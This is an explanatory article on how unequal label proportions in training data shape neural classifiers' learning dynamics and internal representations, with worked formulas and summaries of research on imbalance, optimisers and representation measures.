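# How label proportions in training data shape what a classifier represents

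## Label proportions, and what it means for a network to represent something

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or labels. Hospitals use classifiers to look for disease in scans, and banks to look for fraud. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labeled examples, and some labels usually have more examples than others. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) point out in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* that one class, such as cancer patients, can be 1,000 times rarer than another, such as healthy patients.

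Unequal label proportions in the training data change a classifier's answers, usually in favour of the more common label. They can also change which attributes of the input the network encodes in its internal activations, how strongly it encodes them, and where it places the classes relative to one another. Researchers treat these activations as evidence of what a network has learned, so they need to know how much of the pattern in them comes from the task and how much from the label proportions.

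Consider a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and suppose that 1% of its training images are positive. That figure is realistic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports pneumonia labels on 1.2% of the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana hospital network, but 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

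Such a network has two parts. A stack of layers turns the image x into a list of numbers, the last-layer features Φ(x). A final linear layer then computes a score for each class y:

score_y(x) = w_y · Φ(x) + b_y

Here w_y is the classifier vector, a row of weights with one entry per feature, and b_y is a constant called the bias. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016) explain in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training puts direct pressure on the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. Any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. An input's representation in a given layer is the pattern of activations it produces there.

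### Three kinds of proportion

The label proportion, or class prior, is the share of training examples that have a given label, which here is 1% for pneumonia. Researchers often summarise a dataset's label proportions by its imbalance ratio R, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Here, R is 99.

Prevalence is the share of examples that have some attribute, including attributes the network isn't trained to report. For example, about 80% of the Mount Sinai X-rays whose equipment was recorded came from portable machines. A pneumonia classifier has no output for "portable", but the attribute is present in the images, and the network may encode it.

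The joint proportion describes how often an attribute and a label occur together, and it can vary while the label proportion and the attribute's prevalence stay the same. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and in each 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, from 9.9% positive at NIH and 0.1% at Mount Sinai, through 5% at both, to the reverse, so the label proportion alone would not distinguish them. Networks trained on sets where the rates differed tenfold did better on new images from the same two hospitals than the network trained on the evenly split set, but the gain did not carry over to images from Indiana.

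*Change is Hard* (2023) makes nearly the same distinctions, which it calls class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation. In its formal framework, class imbalance biases the part of the prediction that depends on the label alone, while the other two bias the part that depends on the attribute. It adds the extreme case in which an attribute is missing from training and appears only later.

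### Rare in share and rare in number

Two datasets with the same label proportion can be very different learning problems. If one per cent of the images are positive, a dataset of 1,000 images has 10 positives and a dataset of a million has 10,000.

The statistics of logistic regression make the point precisely. Logistic regression is the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and it has the same form as the final layer of a two-class network whose features no longer change. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, argues that low percentages are harmless in themselves: 20 positives in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be fine, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. With 20 positives in 100,000 the problem is back. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give an approximate formula for the error in a stripped-down model that estimates only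 the intercept (the counterpart of the bias b):

average error ≈ (p − 0.5) / (n p (1 − p))

In this formula, n is the number of examples and p is the share of positives, so np is the number of positives. When positives are rare, the error depends almost entirely on how many there are. With 20 positives, the error is about −0.022 if they make up 10% of the data and −0.025 if they make up 1%. With 2,000 positives at 1%, the error is a hundred times smaller than with 20 at 1%.

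Neural networks are more sensitive to a class's share of the training data, which seems to affect them separately from the number of examples. Buda and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets in which they had removed images from some classes, lowering both share and number. They then tried to separate the two effects by making the classes equal in size without adding new images. Discarding images from the majority classes improved performance in some of the more extreme cases. Repeating images from the minority classes helped almost everywhere, though never enough to match a network trained on the full original dataset. So some of the harm came from the proportions and some from the missing images. For the same total number of images, performance also fell more when half the classes were small than when class sizes declined in even steps, but this is weaker evidence because the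 first arrangement also left more classes with few images.

Most experiments do not attempt this separation, including some that appear to. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) describes its genomic experiment as varying only the class ratio, but the ratio is varied by removing minority examples, so the number of minority examples changes too. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a training set of 400 contains about four of them. Logistic regression missed every minority case at that ratio, and it is hard to say whether this was because minority examples made up only 1% of the training set or because there were only about four.

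### Four ways to measure what a network represents

The word "represents" covers several different findings, depending on the instrument.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a network's frozen activations to predict some attribute. If the probe succeeds on new images, the attribute is present in a form that a linear layer could read. This shows that the information is accessible, but reveals little about how much information there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the necessary information but would not help a person recognize the danger.

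Good probe results are also weak evidence about training. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports reading one simple attribute from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A probe may also find an attribute that the network never uses, or overfit when there are many activations and few examples. Overfitting is one of several probing errors that rare labels make more likely.

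Variance explained runs the prediction in the opposite direction. Lampinen and colleagues fit a linear regression from the attribute to the activations, and ask what share of the variation in the activations it accounts for:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖²)

Here f(x) is the value of the attribute, W holds the regression weights, and φ(x) is the representation after subtracting its mean. (R² is unrelated to the imbalance ratio R.) R² measures how strongly the network represents an attribute, which probe accuracy does not. One of their networks classified two attributes with perfect accuracy, but one attribute explained far more of the variance than the other. R² is correlational, but they also tested for a causal role in one network by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference between the activation patterns for "present" and "absent". This flipped the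 network's output for that attribute and, unless the change was very large, left its output for the other attribute unchanged.

This measure depends on how common an attribute is in the images that the researcher measures on. If the presence of the attribute shifts the activations by a fixed vector d, the shift contributes p(1 − p)‖d‖² to the variance, where p is the attribute's prevalence in those images. The contribution is 0.25‖d‖² at a prevalence of 50% and about 0.01‖d‖² at 1%. A rare attribute can therefore explain much less variance than a common one, even when both shift the activations equally far.

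A more concrete method is to count the individual units whose response to a chosen concept exceeds a threshold. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) uses a similar method on image classifiers, measuring how much each feature contributes to a class's score. The largest single contribution averaged 8.3 for classes with an imbalance above 20 to 1 and 2.6 for the common classes, and for some minority classes only two or three features mattered. Unit counts depend on the threshold and on how the network spreads a concept over its units. Rotating the activations would change the count without changing the performance of the best linear probe or the variance explained.

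The remaining measure is the geometry of the class means, where a class mean is the average of the last-layer features of every example in a class. The lengths of these means and the angles between them describe how the network arranges its classes, and the classifier vectors can be measured in the same way. Balanced data provide a reference, since long training on them tends to spread the classes evenly (a state known as neural collapse). *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) uses the angles between classifier vectors to show that, in a simplified model of training, the vectors of the minority classes become identical once the imbalance ratio passes a threshold.

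The angles and lengths of classifier vectors give no direct information about attributes that are not labels. Lengths need particular care because their relation to class frequency can depend on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with two optimisers, momentum and Adam, on data where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. With momentum, common classes got longer vectors. With Adam, lengths were either unrelated to frequency or shorter for common classes. The two networks had comparable error rates.

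Centring can also mislead. Researchers usually subtract an overall mean before they compare class means, and in the X-ray example the mean over all images is very close to the negative class mean. After subtraction, the positive mean is 99 times as long as the negative one, whatever the network has learned. Subtracting the unweighted average of the two class means avoids this.

### The ideal case

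How much should proportions matter to a network that learns perfectly? Imagine two training sets of X-rays, one half positive and one 1% positive. Pneumonia looks the same in both, and so do healthy lungs. Only the mix differs. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of pneumonia for an image x, with p as the label proportion:

log [P(pneumonia | x) / P(no pneumonia | x)] = log [P(x | pneumonia) / P(x | no pneumonia)] + log [p / (1 − p)]

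The first term on the right, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the image is of pneumonia than of its absence, and it does not depend on p. The second term depends only on p, and is zero at 50% positives and log(1/99), or about −4.6, at 1%. Going from the first training set to the second therefore lowers every image's score by the same amount, about 4.6, so the ranking of the images does not change. For example, an image 20 times more likely under pneumonia than without it has a 95% probability of being positive in the first set and about 17% in the second.

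A network can adjust to label proportions by changing only its biases, leaving its features and classifier vectors as they were. This change is easy to undo afterwards. Menon and colleagues show that, with many classes, subtracting the logarithm of each label proportion from that class's score recovers the best predictions for balanced data. King and Zeng describe the equivalent for logistic regression, where researchers can collect every war and a small random sample of peaceful cases, fit the model, and correct only the intercept.

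The benchmark applies only if each class looks the same at every proportion. Real datasets often violate this condition. For example, Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, so switching from one hospital's data to the other's changes far more than p.

Where the condition holds, label proportions can affect the features only if learning is imperfect. The most obvious source of imperfection is finite data. A network must estimate the likelihood ratio from the examples it has, and a few positives will rarely include the mildest or strangest cases. King and Zeng note that the smallest value in a sample cannot be below the smallest in the population, so a boundary drawn from few positives tends to sit too far towards the positive side.

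When a classifier can fit only a linear function of the features, label proportions can affect more than the intercept. They affect only the intercept if the true log-likelihood ratio is linear, but if it is curved, the best linear fit depends on where most of the examples lie. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied what happens as the number of negatives, N, grows without limit while the positives stay fixed. The intercept falls without limit, roughly as −log N. Under mild conditions, the other coefficients converge to values that depend on the positives only through their average. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their mean greatly changed the intercept but barely changed the six other coefficients.

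If pneumonia came in two visually distinct forms, a linear layer on fixed features would, under extreme imbalance, in effect be fitted to a midpoint that resembles neither. A deep network can avoid this by learning better features if it has enough capacity and data. The limit that a linear classifier approaches as imbalance grows also depends on the loss function, as Glasserman and Li (2021) prove in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the predictions of networks with limited capacity may reflect an effective prior that differs from the label frequencies, in which case subtracting the logarithm of those frequencies corrects by the wrong amount.

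Regularisation, which penalises or caps large weights and activations, also moves a network away from the ideal. Fitting a rare label reduces the average loss only slightly, so training under a tight cap favours common labels. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, tighter caps make the minority classes merge at a lower imbalance ratio. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Networks tend to fit the majority class first, as *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports, so a shorter run leaves less time to learn the others.

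The same study found no harm from imbalance when the classes were well separated. That fits the benchmark, since a shift of 4.6 changes no answers if every image has a log-likelihood ratio above 20 or below −20. Buda and colleagues likewise found that it took roughly 100 times more imbalance to produce a similar drop in performance on handwritten digits than on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

Bayes' rule determines the scores a perfectly trained classifier would produce, but many different sets of features can produce those scores. For example, doubling every feature and halving every classifier vector changes no prediction. Which of these sets a network learns depends on the course of its training, and label proportions influence that course from the first update.

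## How the frequency of a label sets the speed and strength of learning

A network starts training with small random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The loss is an average over training examples, so its gradient is a weighted sum over the classes:

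gradient = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_K g_K

Here p_k is the label proportion of class k, and g_k is the average gradient over that class's examples. Early in training the g_k tend to have similar lengths, so in the X-ray example the negatives supply about 99% of the total.

### Why the minority class can get worse first

Training examples from the two classes usually change the same weights. An untrained two-class network gives every image a probability of about 50%, so each positive example raises the score and each negative example lowers it. All chest X-rays show ribs, lungs and a dark background, so these changes largely oppose each other. If the two classes changed different weights, a small share would only make the minority class slow to learn.

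Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this does harm. For a small step, the loss on the minority class falls only if

1 + C cos α > 0

where α is the angle between the two classes' gradients, and C is the length of the majority's contribution divided by the length of the minority's. On balanced data C is about 1, and the condition fails only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. On imbalanced data C starts out roughly equal to the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of 60, any angle above about 91 degrees raises the minority loss.

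In one experiment by Francazi and colleagues, with 60 majority examples for every minority example, recall (the share of a class's examples that the network classifies correctly) went to 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority within the first pass through the data. They call this the minority initial drop. The minority class starts to improve only once the network has fitted most of the majority examples, because fitting them shrinks the majority's gradient. This gradient has to shrink by a factor that grows with the imbalance ratio, so they expect learning the minority class to take longer as the ratio grows.

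They tested the explanation by rescaling the two classes' contributions to the gradient to equal length at every step, and the drop disappeared. After about 200 passes through the data, the rescaled version had surpassed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. Both runs used the same data, so this is good evidence that unequal gradients, and not just a lack of minority examples, caused the delay.

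Francazi and colleagues found that the drop returned, despite equal lengths, when each step used a small random batch of examples, as most training does. At 60 to 1, a batch of 128 contains about two minority examples, and their average gradient can point far from the average for the whole class. The drop went away in all their experiments when every batch contained equal numbers of examples from each class. They also stress that C governs learning and that the imbalance ratio is only one influence on C. A class that is hard to learn keeps a large gradient for longer, however many examples it has.

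### Learning the average label

Part of the initial drop in loss comes from the network adjusting its bias to the label proportions, which requires no features and which the ideal classifier also does. Suppose the X-ray network ignores its input and gives every image the same probability of pneumonia. At 50%, the loss on each image is 0.69. At 1%, which is the best constant answer, the loss is 0.01 on a negative and 4.6 on a positive. Moving from 50% to 1% cuts the average loss by 92%, but it raises the loss on each positive more than sixfold, and the network then misses every case of pneumonia.

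Networks seem to move towards the average label before they learn to tell inputs apart. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) show this for linear networks with bias terms in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They saw the same early phase in image classifiers, including one trained on two kinds of handwritten digit with one kind twice as common as the other. Removing the bias terms did not prevent it, because ordinary images have enough in common to act as a bias. The phase disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer had pixels in common.

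A fall in minority recall is therefore weak evidence about what a network represents. How long recall takes to recover is better evidence, because recovery requires features that separate the classes.

*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* followed both stages in small networks trained on 30 imbalanced tabular datasets. Accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three passes through the training data, while training accuracy on the minority class usually fell to zero and then recovered. The number of minority cases seemed to matter as well as their share. A mammography dataset with a ratio of 42 to 1 avoided the early collapse, but a bacterial dataset with a ratio of 36 to 1 and similarly separated classes did not. The bacterial dataset had only seven minority cases, and the study split each dataset into at least 32 batches, so most of its batches can't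 have contained a minority case. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests an explanation.

### A network simple enough to solve

A two-layer linear network shows why a class with a small share of the gradient is learned later. Suppose every example of a class has the same input vector, with a 1 in the position for that class and 0 everywhere else. The correct output is the same vector. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then by another, with no nonlinear function in between.

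If the starting weights line up with the classes, each class has a single path through the network, called a mode, with weight u in the first layer and v in the second. The strength of the mode is a = uv, and the output for that class is correct when a = 1. With squared error, a class with label proportion p adds this to the loss:

(p/2)(1 − uv)²

Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at the rates

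du/dt = p v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = p u(1 − uv)

If u and v start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

da/dt = 2p a(1 − a)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived an equation of this kind for inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. In their version a weaker mode both learns more slowly and ends up weaker. Here a rare class's input is exactly as rare as its label, and the general solution that Rubruck and colleagues give shows that the two cancel in the end point. They don't cancel in the speed. Starting from a strength of a₀, the solution is

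a(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/a₀ − 1)e^(−2pt))

and the mode reaches half strength at t = ln(1/a₀ − 1) / 2p. Learning time is proportional to 1/p.

If two classes occur at a ratio of 100 to 1 and both start from a = 0.001, the majority class reaches half strength at about 3.5 time units and the minority class at about 349. When the majority class is 99% learned, at 5.8 time units, the minority class has only grown from 0.001 to 0.0011. If training stopped at 200 time units, the minority class would be at 0.05. With enough time, both reach 1, and the class that was rare can't be identified from the final weights.

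Adding a second layer of weights makes early learning much slower. In a one-layer network, a strength that starts at zero grows as 1 − e^(−pt), and the two classes reach half strength at 0.7 and 70 time units. The rarer class still takes 100 times as long, but there is no plateau. In the two-layer network, each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so both weights barely change while they are tiny.

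### When a delay becomes an absence

Most training includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Adding (L/2)(u² + v²) to the loss for each class changes the equation to

da/dt = 2a(p(1 − a) − L)

The data pulls on a mode in proportion to p, but the penalty pulls equally on every class. With the penalty, the mode settles at a = 1 − L/p if p is greater than L and shrinks to zero otherwise.

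The table shows three classes from a larger problem, with L = 0.02 and a starting strength of 0.001. The last column gives p/(p + L), the result for a one-layer network with the same penalty.

| Label proportion p | Time to half strength without decay | Final strength without decay | Final strength with decay, two layers | Final strength with decay, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
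| 0.05 | 69 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 345 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The two-layer network learns the rarest class late without weight decay and never learns it with weight decay, however long it trains. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not help, because the class's frequency p would stay the same. With decay, the one-layer network still keeps a third of the signal, so the sharp cutoff comes from having two layers. When a mode's two weights are near zero, the reduction in loss from learning it and the decay penalty both grow with the product of the weights, so whichever is larger at the start stays larger.

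The same threshold appears in work on linear autoencoders, which, like this network, learn to reproduce their input. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that weight decay shrinks the directions these networks learn. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives the strength of each learned direction as 1 − λ/σ², where λ is the penalty and σ² is the strength of that direction in the data (here, p).

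This illustration uses L = 0.02, which is large enough to make the effect easy to see. With L = 0.0001, a class would vanish only if it made up at most one example in 10,000.

### Where real networks depart from the model

Real classes share features. A network that has learned edges and textures from common animals can reuse them for a rare one, so it does not have to learn everything about the rare class from that class's examples alone. Shared features can also interfere with learning, as in the early phase when the network learns the average label. The model has no such phase because each class has a separate path, and every class's loss falls from the start.

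The model also assumes that all examples of a class are identical, so they all strengthen the same mode. Label frequency affects learning speed to the extent that examples of a class resemble one another. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, point out that the effect can vanish when all examples are nearly orthogonal to one another, meaning that they have almost no input pattern in common, because the network then learns each one separately and at the same speed, whatever its class.

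Classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as scores grow, so training has no finite end point without decay. Kunstner and colleagues prove that in a one-layer version, the loss on a class falls roughly as 1/(pt), so a class 100 times rarer still needs about 100 times as long to reach the same loss. With decay, the threshold may not be at p = L. Limiting the size of the weights can also make rare classes merge with one another (minority collapse) instead of disappearing one by one.

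The derivation also assumes small, matching starting weights, only linear units and no random batches. The first two assumptions may matter less than expected. Saxe and colleagues found that their solution approximated linear networks with small random starting weights, and also a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem. In practice, the assumption of plain gradient descent matters most.

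### Many rare classes, and a different optimiser

With two classes at 99 to 1, learning the minority class slowly has little effect on the average loss. The effect is larger for a model that predicts the next word, which chooses among tens of thousands of labels. The kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so most words are rare, but the rare words together make up a large part of any text. Kunstner and colleagues call this heavy-tailed class imbalance.

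"Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models" compares two optimisers for training a small GPT-2 language model. It divides the model's vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random batch of data, made little or no progress on the rarest groups. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, made progress on all ten.

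An image experiment tested whether label frequencies caused the gap between gradient descent and Adam. It started with the ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by stamping a small barcode on existing images. Both optimisers easily fitted the original digits. On the extended set, Adam learned both halves of the data, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the half that belonged to the rare classes. The gap remained when each step used the full dataset, so random batches weren't the cause.

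Kunstner and colleagues start their explanation with a problem that has one weight per class. If a class makes up a fraction p of the training examples, t steps of gradient descent with step size s multiply its initial error by (1 − sp)^t. With a step size of 1, a class with p = 0.5 has essentially no error left after 100 steps, while one with p = 0.005 still has 61%. A larger step would help the rare class but make training unstable on the common one. Adam avoids this by dividing each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, which largely cancels p. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Kunstner and colleagues prove that the speed of sign descent in their one-layer problem does not depend on class frequency.

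Later work has confirmed the basic effect and narrowed the claim about Adam. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied a model that predicts each word from the previous one. For word frequencies like those in real text, the number of steps needed for a good fit grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size with gradient descent, but with the square root of vocabulary size with sign descent. When frequencies fall off more steeply, so that a few words make up most of the text, gradient descent scales better.

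In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) simplified a small language model step by step. The gap remained when they froze everything except the final layer, and even when the model had no input and learned only how common each word was. Weight decay made no real difference to the gap, but random batches did. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the sign-based method did worse than SGD on batches of 64 and 1,024 examples, and better on batches of 32,768. Yadav and colleagues note that Adam's own advantage in this setting has not yet been proved.

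This result also limits what we can infer about representations from the gap between optimisers. If the gap appears with frozen features, much of it may come from the final layer's classifier vectors, and a network that scores poorly on rare words could still have useful features for them.

Another account emphasizes step size. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, found that Adam's effective learning rates were 100 to 10,000 times larger than the highest rate SGD could sustain. SGD became unstable at higher rates partly because of sudden gradient spikes and partly because gradients in the output layer were very uneven across words. Capping these gradients let them use a much higher rate for SGD. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the gap in validation loss between SGD and Adam fell from more than 50% to about 2.3%. This fits the frequency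 explanation, since uneven word frequencies are one source of uneven gradients, but it suggests that SGD can get much of Adam's advantage without adjusting the step size for each weight separately. Glentis and colleagues also cite experiments in which the gap narrows when batches are very small.

Learning can still be uneven across classes with Adam. The tabular networks that neglected their minority classes early in training all used it. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole so that no direction dominates the update. When tested on factual knowledge, both did well on common facts, but Muon did better on rare ones. Muon's benefit came mainly from the feed-forward layers and part of the attention layers, where language models appear to store associations,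 so the choice of optimiser seems to have affected what the model stored as well as its final scores. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, Muon learns all classes evenly, whereas Adam's errors can differ widely between classes depending on how the model encodes its inputs.

### Rare inputs and a limited budget

Learning a rare label faster does not always make a classifier more accurate on new examples of it. The tabular networks in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* eventually classified all their training examples correctly, but they still did worse on the minority class when tested on new data. They had fitted the few minority examples without learning a pattern that generalized.

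Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, analysed this trade-off for rare inputs, where the relevant proportion is how often a feature is present, not how often a label occurs. A linear model sees each example once and learns the effects of two independent yes-or-no features, one present in half of the examples and the other rare. Standardisation, a common preparation step, divides each feature by its standard deviation. This makes a rare feature's values much larger, so the model learns its effect faster.

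Suppose a rare feature appears in one of every 10,000 examples, and learning rates are set so that the common feature's effect is learned equally fast with and without standardisation. Standardisation then speeds up learning of the rare feature's effect 2,500 times. It also multiplies by about 6 million the noise variance that each update adds to the estimate of that effect. In around 20,000 training examples, the rare feature will appear about twice.

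Larsson let each method use its best constant learning rate and stopping time, then compared their errors on examples with the rare feature. Standardisation had lower error when the rare feature had a strong effect and the common one a weak effect. When the strengths were reversed, unscaled training had lower error because it learned the common effect well and left the small rare effect mostly unlearned. The proof covers prevalences up to 4% and training budgets in which the rare feature is expected to appear roughly one to four times. With much larger budgets, standardisation eventually has lower error in both cases, provided that the rare feature has some effect.

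## Rare and common attributes in networks that learn both perfectly

A network that learns a rare attribute late or badly will probably encode it weakly too. It is less obvious whether prevalence still affects how strongly the network encodes a rare attribute and a common one once it has learned both equally well. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with small networks and artificial data.

The networks took as input a list of 32 zeros and ones (64, according to the paper's appendix) and had a separate output for each of four attributes. Two attributes were easy because the network only had to copy an input. The other two were hard because the network had to compute whether the sum of four inputs was odd. Flipping any one of the four reverses the answer, so no weighted sum of the inputs can produce it. One easy and one hard attribute were each present in 50% of the examples, and the other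 two were each present in 10%. All four attributes were statistically independent.

The training set had 32,768 examples, so even the rare attributes were each present in about 3,300 of them. Each network had four hidden layers and was trained by stochastic gradient descent, in batches of 512, for up to 500,000 passes through the data. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each attribute explained, and averaged the results over 32 training runs.

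Although the networks reached perfect accuracy and very low loss on all four attributes, the rare attributes tended to explain less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, and the hard ones explained less than the easy ones, differences that could not be inferred from the networks' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common attributes receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. For attributes that the network copies, an input of 0 contributes nothing to the gradient of the weights leaving that input. In a batch of 512, about 256 examples therefore update the weights for the common attribute, and about 51 update those for the rare one.

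### The gap that measurement alone produces

Recall that variance explained contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the attribute's prevalence in the data used for measurement. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the network encoded rare and common attributes in exactly the same way. To see where the factor comes from, let d be the average activations when an attribute is present minus the average when it is absent. The overall average lies between the two group averages, at a distance of (1 − p)‖d‖ from the "present" group and p‖d‖ from the "absent" group. The variance that the attribute explains is the average of the squared distances:

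p(1 − p)²‖d‖² + (1 − p)p²‖d‖² = p(1 − p)‖d‖²

This holds even if the attribute shifts some inputs' activations further than others, since d is an average. Dividing by the total variance gives R², the share explained. Within one network the total is the same for every attribute, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

R²(common) / R²(rare) = (0.25 / 0.09) × ‖d(common)‖² / ‖d(rare)‖²

Even if the two shifts are equally long, the common attribute explains 2.8 times as much variance as the rare one. The full factor applies to this experiment because the training, validation and test data came from the same distribution, so the rare attributes were present in about 10% of the test examples too.

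The paper plots the variance explained by the four attributes but does not give the values or compare the gaps with 2.8. The table shows what gaps of different sizes would imply.

| Variance explained, common ÷ rare | Length of d, rare ÷ common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.18 |
| 2.8 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

A gap below 2.8 would mean that the rare attribute shifts the activations further than the common one, even though it explains less variance. So the lower variance explained by rare attributes does not show that training encoded them more weakly.

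For the easy attributes, an untrained network should already show a gap of this kind, of roughly 2.8. Turning on a rare input changes the input vector as much as turning on a common one, and a layer of random weights will, on average, produce output changes of about the same size for both.

Psychologists have met the same problem when comparing two groups of people. McGrath and Meyer's *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (2006) contrasts the correlation, which depends on how common each group is, with the standardised mean difference, which doesn't. Suppose two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations on a test. The correlation between group and test score is 0.37 if the groups are equally large, but only 0.11 if one makes up 2% of the sample. The variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, falls about elevenfold even though the difference between the groups has not changed.

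McGrath and Meyer consider neither measure better in general, and the same is true for networks. Variance explained is the right measure for predicting which attributes will dominate an analysis that favours high-variance directions, such as principal component analysis. It is a poor measure of the effect of prevalence during training, because it depends on both the length of d and the make-up of the test data.

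### How to isolate a learned difference

The simplest remedy is to compare the lengths of d directly. Researchers who have only the R² values can divide each by p(1 − p), which gives the squared length of d up to a constant factor that is the same for every attribute in the network.

Another remedy is to measure the trained network on new data in which every attribute is present in half the examples, which is easy with artificial inputs. The factor is then 0.25 for all four attributes, so any remaining gap between two attributes of equal difficulty must come from the network. The reverse experiment would also help. If a network trained on balanced data shows a gap when measured on data where one attribute has a prevalence of 10%, training can't explain that gap.

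An attribute with a prevalence of 90% would provide a further test. The factor p(1 − p) is the same at 90% as at 10%, so the two attributes should explain equal variance if measurement alone is responsible. If the number of updates from examples with the attribute matters, the one at 90% should explain more.

Even the length of d needs careful interpretation, because the trade-off between larger features and smaller classifier vectors also applies to single hidden units in these networks. One unit's contribution to d can double without changing the network's answers. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analyse such changes in networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, so that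 features count in proportion to their contribution to the network's function.

Ordinary training may not produce that version. If d were consistently shorter for rare attributes across the 32 runs, this would be good evidence that prevalence affects training, but not that the networks compute rare attributes differently.

### Does learning something first leave a trace?

Learning order can explain a gap at the end of training only if whatever the network learns first keeps some advantage. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, a yes-or-no attribute would be learned at a speed proportional to its variance, which is again p(1 − p), if bias terms account for the average. An attribute present in 10% of examples would therefore take 2.8 times as long to learn as one present in 50%, but without weight decay both would end up equally strong.

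Lampinen and colleagues found such an advantage in a separate experiment that varied difficulty instead of prevalence. The networks learned one easy and one hard attribute, each present in half of the examples. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Since p(1 − p) is the same for both attributes, the gap comes from how the networks represent them. A gap this large implies that d is roughly three times as long for the easy attribute.

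The easy attribute's share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard attribute. An attribute learned early may therefore gain strength from later, unrelated learning. Prevalence could work the same way, by causing the network to learn common attributes earlier.

To separate learning order from difficulty, the 2024 study trained some networks on one attribute until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy attribute made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard attribute narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy attribute still explained more, overtaking the hard one soon after the network began to learn the easy one.

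Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard attribute in several ways. It might respond to particular combinations of the four inputs and only later combine these responses into "odd" or "even". A regression whose only input is whether the sum is odd would miss much of that activity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a second regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 possible combinations of inputs. When the network had learned both attributes together, a large gap remained. When it had learned the hard attribute first, the gap vanished, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard attribute.

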